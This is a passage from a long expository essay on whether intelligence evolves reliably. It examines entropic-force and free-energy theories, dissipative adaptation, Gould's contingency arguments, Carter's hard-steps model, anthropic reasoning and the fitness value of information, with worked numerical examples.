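Suppose, for example, that a particle in a corridor of five squares has to move one square left or right at each step, and that all paths count equally. It has 2 possible two-step paths from either end, 3 from the squares next to the ends, and 4 from the middle. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

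In the simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre. A pole hinged to a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upright above the pivot, where a small movement of the pivot can send it either way. Most strikingly, tool use and social cooperation appeared in simple simulated systems that had no explicit goal. *Causal Entropic Forces* describes these two behaviours as defining the human "cognitive niche".

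However, real poles fall over. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, but that doesn't mean a pole will move now so as to have more options in a few seconds' time. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed the force and built simulations that included it, as Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) explains. Hewitt's *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (2013) attributes the balancing pole to "a modified version of thermodynamics". Critics can fairly say that Wissner-Gross and Freer put the force in by hand. Something has to survey the possible futures and push the system towards the states that keep the most of them open, and in the simulations the computer did this. In nature, the obvious candidate would be a brain, but the theory was supposed to explain why brains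 exist.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, doubts that the formula produces the force at all. In models of this type, a path consists of predictable motion plus random kicks, and the entropy added at each step depends only on the size of the kicks. If the kicks are the same size everywhere, paths have the same entropy wherever they begin. $S_c$ is then flat, so there is no uphill direction for a force to follow. The corridor gives a force only because its ends take options away. But in the published simulations, particles bounce off the walls, and Kappen argues that a bounce only mirrors the path the particle would otherwise have taken.

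Kappen considers two ways a force could still arise. One is to treat time as continuous and measure entropy relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. The other is that some variables are hidden, which might explain the tool-use and cooperation results but not the balanced pole. If Kappen is right, the simulations don't show that the stated rule balanced the pole, only that some rule did.

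The theory can be used more modestly to describe capable agents. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies it to groups of animals, treats the principle as a statement about our knowledge of a system's future path. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an AI system can pursue its goals better if it keeps its options open. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, found the original paper interesting and sober, and thought its critics Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis were mainly attacking the broader claims Wissner-Gross made for it, especially in a video for his start-up.

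The paper doesn't provide enough to support the broader claim, made in Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, that intelligent behaviour emerges from "an agent's effort to ensure its freedom of action". That claim already assumes an agent that makes efforts. Keeping options open also isn't always the intelligent choice, since a bird sitting on its eggs gives up the chance to be almost anywhere else.

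### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that some things persist. A fish stays alive only while its temperature, oxygen supply and so on remain within narrow limits, so over its life it has to keep encountering the conditions that are normal for a fish. In the language of probability, it has to avoid observations that would be surprising for the kind of thing it is. It can't easily calculate how surprising an observation is, because that would mean considering every possible cause. What it can do is reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, called variational free energy:

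$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

In this formula, $o$ is what the system observes and $z$ is the hidden cause. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise. The first term measures how far the system's current belief about the cause, $q(z)$, is from the best belief given the observation, $p(z \mid o)$. It is zero when the two agree.

One example is a rabbit that hears a rustle. Before the rustle, the chance of wind was 90% and the chance of a fox was 10%. The chance of a rustle is 10% with wind and 90% with a fox, so the overall chance is 18%, and after a rustle wind and fox are equally likely. If the rabbit still gives wind a 90% chance, its free energy is 2.08. If it lowers that to 50%, its free energy falls to 1.71, which is the surprise of the rustle. It can reduce its free energy further only by acting, for example by going into its burrow, where rustles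 and foxes are both less common. Perception and action thus both reduce free energy, perception by improving beliefs and action by changing what there is to perceive.

According to Friston's principle, anything that persists and exchanges influences with the outside through a boundary can be described as reducing its free energy. Its internal states behave as if they were inferring what lies beyond the boundary. This free energy isn't measured in joules, though researchers have tried to relate it to physical energy. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* argues that reducing it also maximises the information that a brain's internal states carry about its senses, and examines what this implies for the brain's energy use.

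Critics object that the free-energy description fits too many things. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam can fall into step, and each can be said to "predict" the other. A thermostat keeps its room at an unsurprising temperature. A granite boulder can last far longer than any animal, mostly because it is hard. If all of these count as reducing free energy, the principle doesn't explain why some things that persist have brains.

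Defenders reply that systems differ in how far ahead their implied predictions reach. A thermostat reacts to the present temperature, while an animal that plans has to model the results of different actions. They also compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which physicists use to build testable models but don't test on its own. Both points have some force, and the first helps distinguish thermostats from animals that plan. But it doesn't explain when matter that only reacts should give rise to matter that plans. A boulder persists without planning, so an explanation of planners still has to identify what favours them over boulders.

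### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England asks which structures tend to form when an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy. Suppose that a system starts in condition $S$ and could end up in either $A$ or $B$. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, gives the relation that England derived with Nikolai Perunov and Robert Marsland, which in slightly simpler notation is

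$$\frac{P(S \to A)}{P(S \to B)} = e^{-\Delta E/k_B T} \times \frac{P^*(A \to S)}{P^*(B \to S)} \times \frac{\langle e^{-W/k_B T}\rangle_{B}}{\langle e^{-W/k_B T}\rangle_{A}}$$

The first factor favours whichever outcome has less energy, where $\Delta E$ is the energy of $A$ minus that of $B$. The second compares the chances of the reverse journeys, and so measures how easily the system can move between its starting point and each outcome. The third factor, which is new, contains averages over the different ways of reaching each outcome, where $W$ is the work that the system takes in and dissipates as heat on the way.

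If the first two factors are equal to 1, and the system always dissipates $5\,k_B T$ on the way to $A$ and $3\,k_B T$ on the way to $B$, then $A$ is $e^2$, or about seven times, as likely as $B$. Reliability also matters. If the system instead dissipated $10\,k_B T$ half the time and nothing the other half on the way to $A$, the average would still be $5\,k_B T$, but $A$ would be only a tenth as likely as $B$. Other things being equal, driven matter therefore tends to end up in arrangements that it reached by reliably absorbing and dissipating energy. It can look as though the matter has adapted to its energy source, although the formula requires no copying. Ueltzhöffer cites simulations in which this kind of organisation appeared.

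Dissipating energy doesn't require intelligence either. Ueltzhöffer himself asks what distinguishes living, intelligent systems from stars, flames, lightning and Jupiter's Great Red Spot, all of which dissipate energy. The answer can't be size or lifespan, since the Sun is far larger and longer-lived than our biosphere but relatively simple. "Other things being equal" is also a demanding condition, because a structure that dissipates energy very well may be so hard to reach that the difficulty cancels its advantage.

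Dissipative adaptation also seems to conflict with *The thermodynamics of prediction*. It favours structures with a history of dissipating a lot of energy, whereas in the paper prediction follows from wasting little. Ueltzhöffer tries to turn this conflict into an explanation of intelligence. Every structure that lives off a flow of energy is itself a new store of energy for something else to live off. The Sun fuses hydrogen and gives off light, and life on Earth feeds on the light. One could continue the series with grazing animals that feed on plants and predators that feed on grazers. The available energy shrinks from one level to the next, but the energy a structure needs to maintain itself doesn't necessarily shrink with it. Eventually only very efficient structures can maintain themselves, and by the 2012 theorem, an efficient structure with a memory has to be predictive. The second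 law still favours such a structure over having nothing at that level, because the structure dissipates energy that would otherwise remain stored.

This is an ingenious way to join the two theories, and it offers one way selection could work where nothing copies itself, because structures that can't get enough energy to maintain themselves fall apart. But that is only sorting, as with hurricanes. The argument also shares a weakness with the 2012 theorem, since a structure short of energy can save it by having less memory as well as by having better memory. Ueltzhöffer says only that the pressure for efficiency is "likely" to increase up the hierarchy, and he proposes a simulation to look for predictive behaviour but doesn't report one.

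*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* goes further and makes efficiency the definition of intelligence, as the work a system does on its surroundings divided by the information it irreversibly processes:

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

A system can raise this ratio by doing more with its information or by processing less of it. By design, the definition doesn't specify how the system controls its behaviour, so a high score needn't involve learning or flexible problem-solving. Evidence that nature favours a high $\chi$ therefore wouldn't be evidence that it favours intelligence in the ordinary sense.

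### How far each argument gets along the chain

None of the four establishes the first link, copying with inherited variation. Dissipative adaptation comes nearest, because it might help explain how matter became organised enough for copying to begin. On its own, it explains little about the later links. Ueltzhöffer's hierarchy is an attempt to extend it to the fourth link, continuing pressure, but remains a conjecture.

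The free energy principle and causal entropic forces are both relevant to the second link, that some variants use information better than others. The principle offers a common measure of how well a system's beliefs fit its observations, and causal entropic forces could generate behaviour that looks clever, if the formula can be repaired. Neither establishes the third link, that systems which do better on these measures gain more than they use up.

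*The thermodynamics of prediction* does contribute to the third link, by proving that useless memory wastes energy. In a brain, that waste is negligible compared with the energy the neurons use, so it can't explain why an animal would have a brain in the first place. None of these formulas supports the fifth link, human-level ability, because they don't distinguish a mind that can do astronomy from a much simpler predictor.

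## The case that human-level intelligence was an accident

The fifth link, from clever animals to human-level ability, has held at least once. People who call the result an accident think it held by luck and would usually fail on another planet like Earth, or on Earth if evolution ran again. According to The Space Review, some of the best-known evolutionary biologists of the 20th century dismissed the prospect of humanlike intelligence elsewhere. They based their argument on the number of species that never developed it. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter reached much the same conclusion from how long human-level intelligence took to evolve on Earth.

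### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected almost any replay to turn out very differently, with nothing like humans in it. He argued from the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about half a billion years old, where many strange animals whose lines later died out lie alongside a small, unimpressive relative of the vertebrates. Gould thought nothing about that relative suggested its line would survive. If it had died out too, there might have been no fish, birds or people. Conway Morris, who helped to describe the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion from them, so the fossils alone evidently don't settle the question.

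We can't rerun the history of life on Earth, but we can repeat evolution on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. He and his colleagues kept them dividing for decades on a small daily ration of glucose and froze samples along the way. The broth also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. The bacteria ran out of glucose every day, yet some 30,000 generations passed before one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat the citrate.

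Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, who reported the result in 2008, restarted that population from frozen samples taken at many points in its history. Citrate use evolved again in a few of the reruns, and only in ones that began from later samples. At some stage the population had evidently acquired a change that did not itself let it eat citrate but made that ability more likely to evolve.

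This is contingency in Gould's sense. All twelve populations had the same ancestor, the same food shortage and the same unused citrate, but what each could evolve next depended on its own past. How long citrate use took to evolve also depended on the conditions. Other microbiologists later got *E. coli* to use citrate after far fewer generations by keeping the bacteria for long periods with little else to eat. One success in twelve populations is also far more frequent than one in a billion, and a planet has many more than twelve populations evolving at once.

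### Spreading away from a wall

In *Full House* (1996), Gould granted that the most complex living things have become more complex over time, but denied that this requires any pressure towards complexity. Life began close to the least complexity that a living cell can have. A lineage that started next to this "wall" could become more complex but hardly less so, so random change would spread lineages towards greater complexity.

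Suppose that each of 10,000 lineages starts at the wall and takes steps up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at the wall can only step up. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 steps above the wall. Nearly three-quarters are within 10 steps of it, and about 35 of the 10,000 are at least 30 steps up. After 400 steps, the average has doubled to 16, and about one lineage in seven is at least 30 steps up. Someone who followed only the record-holders would see steady progress, even though every lineage above the wall was always as likely to step down as up.

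Most organisms are in fact near the wall. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, compared with about 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. So the rise of the most complex organisms is poor evidence for the fourth link, continuing pressure, because it would have happened even without it. Better evidence would be lineages that were already far from the wall and still became more complex more often than they became simpler.

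Progress slows down in the model of an undirected walk, where doubling the average took four times as long. But the biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, points out that the number of species seems to have grown fastest in the most recent geological records, which suggests that complexity promotes more complexity. This acceleration fits an undirected walk less well, though part of it may come from younger rocks preserving more fossils.

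Even without feedback, a random walk that starts at Gould's wall eventually reaches any level of complexity, so some increase was close to inevitable. But the walk doesn't make any particular kind of complexity likely. A lineage can become more complex without becoming more intelligent, by evolving more types of cell, a stranger life cycle or a more elaborate shell. If most of the available complexity is of these kinds, the walk could go on for a very long time without reaching a mind that can do astronomy.

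### One species out of millions

Mayr judged how probable a trait was by counting how many times it had evolved. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports his conclusion that the evolution of image-forming eyes was "not at all improbable", since they have evolved perhaps 40 times. By the same test, human-level intelligence looks very improbable, because it has evolved once. In a passage that PBS reprints, Gould pointed out that it arose among some 200 species of primates, within some 4,000 species of mammals, while there are more than half a million species of beetles.

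How strongly the count supports this case depends on what we treat as a chance to evolve human-level intelligence. Dornhaus calculates that if every species now on Earth had a chance, the success rate is about one in 10 million. In her other calculation, if the first species to succeed prevents all others from doing so, the planet had only one chance and the success rate is 100%, but a sample of one tells us almost nothing. She adds that a proper count would include extinct species and leave out lineages too closely related to have had separate chances.

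Mayr's count is better evidence that human-level intelligence is unlikely to evolve in any one species than that it is unlikely to evolve on a planet. Just as clever animals could be almost certain to appear somewhere while most lineages stayed simple, human-level intelligence could be very unlikely in each species but likely to appear in at least one. If each of 10 million species had an independent one-in-10-million chance of evolving it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

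Dornhaus also asks why only humans have this ability, and finds the usual answers unsatisfying. If the African savannah favored intelligence, it should have done so in the many other large mammals that live there. If hunting in clever groups was the cause, the same pressure should have acted on other primates. Social group size, which the earlier case for an arms race relied on, predicts intelligence poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. Larger brains also brought no obvious success at first, since early human populations did not grow as brains expanded and may have shrunk severely at about the same time.

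Dornhaus therefore favours sexual selection, in which a trait such as the peacock's tail spreads because it attracts mates or impresses rivals, even if it makes survival harder. Which trait gets exaggerated is largely arbitrary, so closely related species can differ greatly, and the exaggeration can happen quickly even when it is a great burden to the animal. Sexual selection would explain why, in her view, the human brain grew fast, set humans apart from their nearest relatives and offered no clear survival benefit. She concludes that learning, memory and problem-solving are probably common wherever there is life, but that human-level intelligence may be as rare as a peacock's tail.

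The sexual selection hypothesis explains well why human-level intelligence is rare, but it may predict too little. Dornhaus holds that a scientific explanation has to predict how intelligent unstudied species will be, and an arbitrary process makes few such predictions. Unlike peacocks' tails, large brains also occur in both sexes. Sexual selection can produce that result if both sexes are choosy, but this needs separate evidence. Models of human brain growth offer a more direct way to compare this hypothesis with ecological and social explanations. Even if sexual selection did drive the last stage, so many species choose their mates that such an "accident" could be likely somewhere, just as sexual selection has made extravagant ornaments common among birds.

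### Whether the first species prevents a second

Shulman and Bostrom reply to Mayr that humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user so firmly that a second such species would have little room to evolve. If this usually happens, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet, even if its kind of intelligence evolves easily.

Mills and colleagues suggest that human-level intelligence may have evolved more than once among human relatives, and that our own species then "pulled up the ladder" by driving the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals, who were in any case such close relatives that they would be a weak example of independent evolution. Mills and colleagues add that researchers have struggled to find any single ability behind human technology that has no counterpart in other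 animals, which makes it harder to say exactly what evolved only once.

Some events that seem to have happened once may have happened several times, because evidence of earlier cases can also disappear. Biologists long treated the origin of chloroplasts as a single event more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently taken in photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plant. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

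For human-level intelligence, this reply covers only a short period, because a dominant species can prevent rivals only after it exists. Dornhaus gives 50,000 to 250,000 years as the usual range for the age of human-like intelligence, and animals with complex nervous systems had existed for hundreds of millions of years before that. Pre-emption can explain why there is no second such species now, but not why there were none 100 million years ago.

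Dornhaus treats this late arrival as further evidence that human-level intelligence was improbable, because more than 99.99% of Earth's history passed without it. But any species that can ask how likely its intelligence was will probably ask soon after gaining that ability, and so will find that its intelligence is new. It is more useful to compare how long intelligence took to evolve with the total time available for it to evolve.

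### Carter's hard steps

Carter compared the time observers took to appear on Earth, nearly 5 billion years, with the total time the Sun will burn hydrogen, about 10 billion years. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star.

He then considered the average time that evolution would need to produce such observers on a planet that lasted indefinitely. If that time were much shorter than the Sun's life, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence, since we have no biological reason to expect the two to match. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time before observers evolved. On the few where observers did evolve, they would typically appear after a good part of the available time had passed, as they did on Earth. Carter chose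 this last possibility, which implies that intelligent observers are very rare.

The mathematics starts from a hard step, a transition whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row. This is easy if you have hundreds of throws, but with only a dozen it would count as hard. Let $\tau_i$ be the average wait for step $i$. If $\tau_i$ is much longer than the available time $t$, the chance of completing that step is about $t/\tau_i$. The chance of completing $n$ such steps in order is then about

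$$P(t) = \frac{t^n}{n!\;\tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n}$$

To find the chance that a planet finishes by time $t$, given that it finishes at some point in a habitable window of length $T$, divide $P(t)$ by $P(T)$. All the unknown waiting times cancel, and what remains is

$$P(\text{finished by } t \mid \text{finished by } T) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

On average, a successful planet finishes after a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of its window, which leaves $T/(n+1)$ unused. More recent estimates suggest that the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, long before its hydrogen runs out. With 4.5 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, $T$ is 5.6 billion years, and the formula gives these results:

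| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did | Average time left, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.27 |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 |

The figure for seven steps is close to the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) develops tests of this kind. Earth's history is consistent with a handful of hard steps, but not with hundreds. Watson (2008) gives a best guess of about four, and Carter suggests between four and eight.

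Hanson uses the example of a burglar to explain why hard steps that are all completed in time take about equally long, however difficult each one is. The burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In one successful attempt, the two easy locks took 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. Someone who saw only those times couldn't tell the one-hour lock from the 100-hour lock. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones in successful attempts, because an attempt succeeds only if every lock opens within the hour.

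Biologists use the same mathematics to study cancer, where they can also observe cases in which the steps aren't completed. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that it has described the onset of cancer since 1953. To become cancerous, a cell has to acquire several mutations, typically six or seven in humans, and each is very unlikely in any one cell during a lifetime. But a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The timing of cancer follows the predicted power law. That supports the mathematics, but it doesn't tell us whether the history of life consisted of such steps.

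The six steps Carter prefers are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals, and humans. Only the last step concerns brains, so if he is right, human-level intelligence is rare mainly because its early prerequisites are rare. It might still follow fairly often once a planet has animals.

Given that the final hard step has just happened, the model implies that the earlier ones should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. With six steps in all, the chance that any of the other five fell within the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is only about 0.7%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that this period probably contained at most one hard step. The growth of the human brain may therefore have involved one very lucky event, but it is unlikely to have involved several.

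Because the waiting times cancel, the argument also can't establish how rare the result is. With six steps that each take ten times the habitable window on average, about one planet in 700 million succeeds. If each step takes 100 times the window, the proportion is a million times smaller. Successful planets would show the same timing in both cases.

The power law also makes it hard to explain why we live around a star like the Sun, this early in the universe's history. Smaller stars are much more common and last much longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them, so most observers should live around small stars, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet suitable for advanced life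 lasts more than 50 billion years. Their explanation is that fast-expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for species like ours to appear. Alternatively, planets around small stars may be bad places for life, for example because of stellar flares, or the steps may not have been hard.

### Windows that opened late

Mills and colleagues defend that last possibility. Carter rejected a short average time partly because he found it hard to think of anything that could have greatly delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in Earth's history, argue that the planet itself caused the delay. It could not have supported humans for most of its past, so the time we took to evolve should be counted only from when it could.

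Their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest-altitude human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until 420 to 400 million years ago, when about 91% of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need about 88% of the present level. Animals and cells with nuclei needed far less oxygen, but they probably could not appear until it first built up in the air, no later than 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

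The calculation changes a great deal if the window starts later. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and closes 1.1 billion years from now, we arrived a little over a quarter of the way through it. Under Carter's formula, the chance of arriving that early would be 27% with one hard step within the window, 7% with two and 2% with three, so our early arrival is evidence against many hard steps. On this view, the timing gives little reason to think that the route from early land animals to humans was improbable.

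Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007, arguing that because most of it came from living things, its late build-up was part of biological evolution and not an outside limit on it. In his view, oxygen built up late because the steps that produced it were themselves hard, or because it followed from a step that was. Mills and colleagues reply that once bacteria had evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, its build-up may have been only a matter of time. The disagreement therefore depends on whether that photosynthesis, and the geological changes that let oxygen accumulate, were likely. Mills and colleagues concede that if the geological changes were improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, in which the improbable steps were geological rather than biological.

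Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, objects that the windows don't explain why the major transitions are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, or why the typical gap is about as long as Earth will remain habitable. The hard-steps model predicts both. Mills and colleagues acknowledge the pattern. The gaps between their five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

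The even spacing is weaker support than it sounds, because the model predicts evenness only on average. In any one successful history, the gaps should vary a lot. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap should be about 85% of its mean, but for the actual list it is between 25% and 50%. With so few gaps, the difference could be chance, or it could arise because researchers naturally propose well-spaced milestones. The match with the remaining time is harder to dismiss, but it is one number, and estimates of how long the biosphere will last range from about 1 to 1.9 billion years.

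Another rival explanation is that catastrophes such as asteroid impacts repeatedly set evolution back. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, generalises Carter's model to include events that undo a completed step. Shulman and Bostrom think plausible rates of catastrophe have a modest effect on the number of hard steps, because a longer period also gives evolution more chances to succeed.

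Mills and colleagues propose a test of Carter's model. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find few oxygen-rich atmospheres on Earth-like planets. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets that are old enough, and so should signs of technology. The researchers don't claim that they have falsified the model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

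### What our own existence can show

Carter considers only planets that produced observers, and philosophers disagree about how to reason from such a sample. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. On the first, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. On the second, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Whichever is true, every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, it seems that we can't tell from our own existence which hypothesis is right.

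Whether that is true depends on a problem that Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, meaning all the observers you might have been. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone who exists is in your position either way. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you should be about 99% confident of heads, because you were certain to be there after heads and had a one in a hundred chance after tails.

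Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are each 50% likely.

The disagreement is much larger when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, so evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the timing of past steps or the intelligence of octopuses and crows. Self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis implies that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all other evidence made extraordinary luck a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in self-indication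 should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve.

However, the self-indication assumption favours evolution of intermediate difficulty, in which intelligence arises fairly reliably but slowly, rather than the easiest possible evolution. Intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer civilisations would find that theirs had come so late, and if it were very common, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before us. The assumption also favours explanations for why we see no one else that allow for many species like ours, for example that interstellar travel is impossible.

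So Carter's conclusion that observers are extremely rare needs something like self-sampling as well as hard steps. Both self-sampling and the alternative, self-indication, have problems. Self-sampling can give different answers depending on who belongs in the reference class, and there is no agreed way to decide that. Self-indication implies that if there is any chance the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. It also almost settles how difficult evolution was before we consider the fossil evidence, which many people will take as a reason to distrust it. Under self-sampling, where that evidence matters, Shulman and Bostrom find the evidence mixed. Timing is evidence against very easy evolution, while convergent intelligence and the small number of hard steps are evidence against many of the ways it could have been extremely hard.

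### From evolution to artificial intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to settle these questions because the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence, since blind evolution did. In one version of the argument, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be all that difficult. In another, engineers could copy the process by running evolution on fast enough computers. Both versions fail if Earth was one lucky planet among 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because evolution's success here would then be little evidence of how difficult the problem is.

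Luck in the early steps of evolution would matter less to engineers trying to build intelligence, because they have electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell. They mostly need to know how hard it was to get from simple nervous systems to human brains, and convergent evolution provides the most evidence against luck at that stage.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of intelligence, starting with the number of neurons. If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and they multiplied this by ten to include other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing power by 10⁹. Simulating a neuron takes from about one operation per second to about 10¹⁰, depending on the level of detail. They put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second,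 though the lowest of these inputs give 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. If computers improved tenfold every 6.7 years, a century of progress would add only about 15 powers of ten. Better methods could reduce the total, since much of natural selection acts on traits like resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

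AI has since advanced without replaying evolution, mainly through neural networks that adjust their own connections as they train on human writing and set tasks. As of 2021, evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to leading systems (Hannun, *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The success of neural networks has barely reduced the uncertainty about how hard it is for a human-level mind to evolve, because the engineers started with the writings of a species that already had one.

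## The case that intelligence evolves only where it pays

Human-level intelligence evolved once, but many lineages have gained lesser mental abilities, and some have lost them again. Cognitive ecology is the branch of biology that studies which conditions favour which abilities. Its basic rule, according to Dornhaus, is that selection favours an ability only where the benefits to an individual's reproduction outweigh the drawbacks. A favoured ability should improve until further improvement would reduce reproduction, and it should decline if it no longer gives a net benefit.

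For intelligence to evolve, it has to benefit the individuals that have it. A better brain might one day save a species from a drought, but that future benefit doesn't help individuals with better brains leave more offspring now. Selection on individuals can even drive a species extinct, and Dornhaus mentions sabre-toothed cats as a possible example.

### What intelligence costs

An animal needs energy to build and maintain nervous tissue and sense organs, whether or not it uses its intelligence. Thinking takes more, because neurons need energy to fire. Energy that goes into a brain can't go into offspring. Cabbage white butterflies that learn better have fewer eggs, for example, and selection experiments on flies and fish have found similar tradeoffs.

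Another disadvantage of a large brain is that it takes a long time to grow and train, which delays breeding. Suppose every mother leaves two daughters. If daughters breed at one year old, a mother has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ descendants in the generation born ten years later. If they breed at two years old, she has only $2^5 = 32$. To keep up, the slow breeders would need four daughters each. Delay is a disadvantage even in a population that isn't growing, because a juvenile can die before it breeds. If one juvenile in five dies each year, three extra years of childhood roughly halve the number that reach adulthood.

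Dornhaus thinks that some of the most important drawbacks of intelligence may not be physiological. Gathering information takes time that an animal could spend gathering food. The animal also makes mistakes until it has learned, and some of them are fatal. A bird that had to learn from experience which snakes are dangerous might die the first time it met one.

### How much a cue is worth

These costs come in energy, time and deaths, while the benefit is a better choice, so comparing them requires a common measure. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, use growth. They define the value of information as the increase in a lineage's long-run growth rate that comes from responding to a cue about its environment. This is also the highest price at which selection would still favour the ability to read the cue. They proved that the value can't exceed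 the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which is the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty:

$$\Delta G \;\le\; I(E;C) = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

$H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the environment before the cue, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after it. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Growth can also be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling each generation.

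Suppose an annual plant grows where wet and dry years are equally common and follow no pattern. Each of its offspring is suited to either wet or dry years, and leaves 4 young in the right kind of year and none in the wrong kind. If all the offspring were suited to wet years, the plant's line would die out in the first dry year. Without a cue to the coming year's weather, the plant's best strategy is to make half its offspring of each type. Half of them then succeed every year, and the line grows by a yearly factor of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Desert annuals do something like it by spreading the germination of their seeds over several years, so that one drought doesn't kill them all.

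Now suppose that the plant can sense a cue, perhaps the temperature in winter, that points to the right kind of year 90% of the time. Trusting it completely would be a disaster, because the first wrong cue would end the line. The best strategy is to match the bets to the odds, with 90% of the offspring suited to the year that the cue points to and 10% suited to the other. In nine years out of ten the line then grows by a factor of $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, and in the tenth it shrinks to $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ of its size. Growth multiplies from year to year, so the typical yearly factor is

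$$3.6^{0.9} \times 0.4^{0.1} \approx 2.89.$$

That is 1.44 times the growth without the cue. Since $2^{0.53} \approx 1.44$, the cue adds 0.53 bits of growth.

The same number comes out of the uncertainty alone. Before the cue, the year is a coin toss, which is 1 bit. After it, the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is

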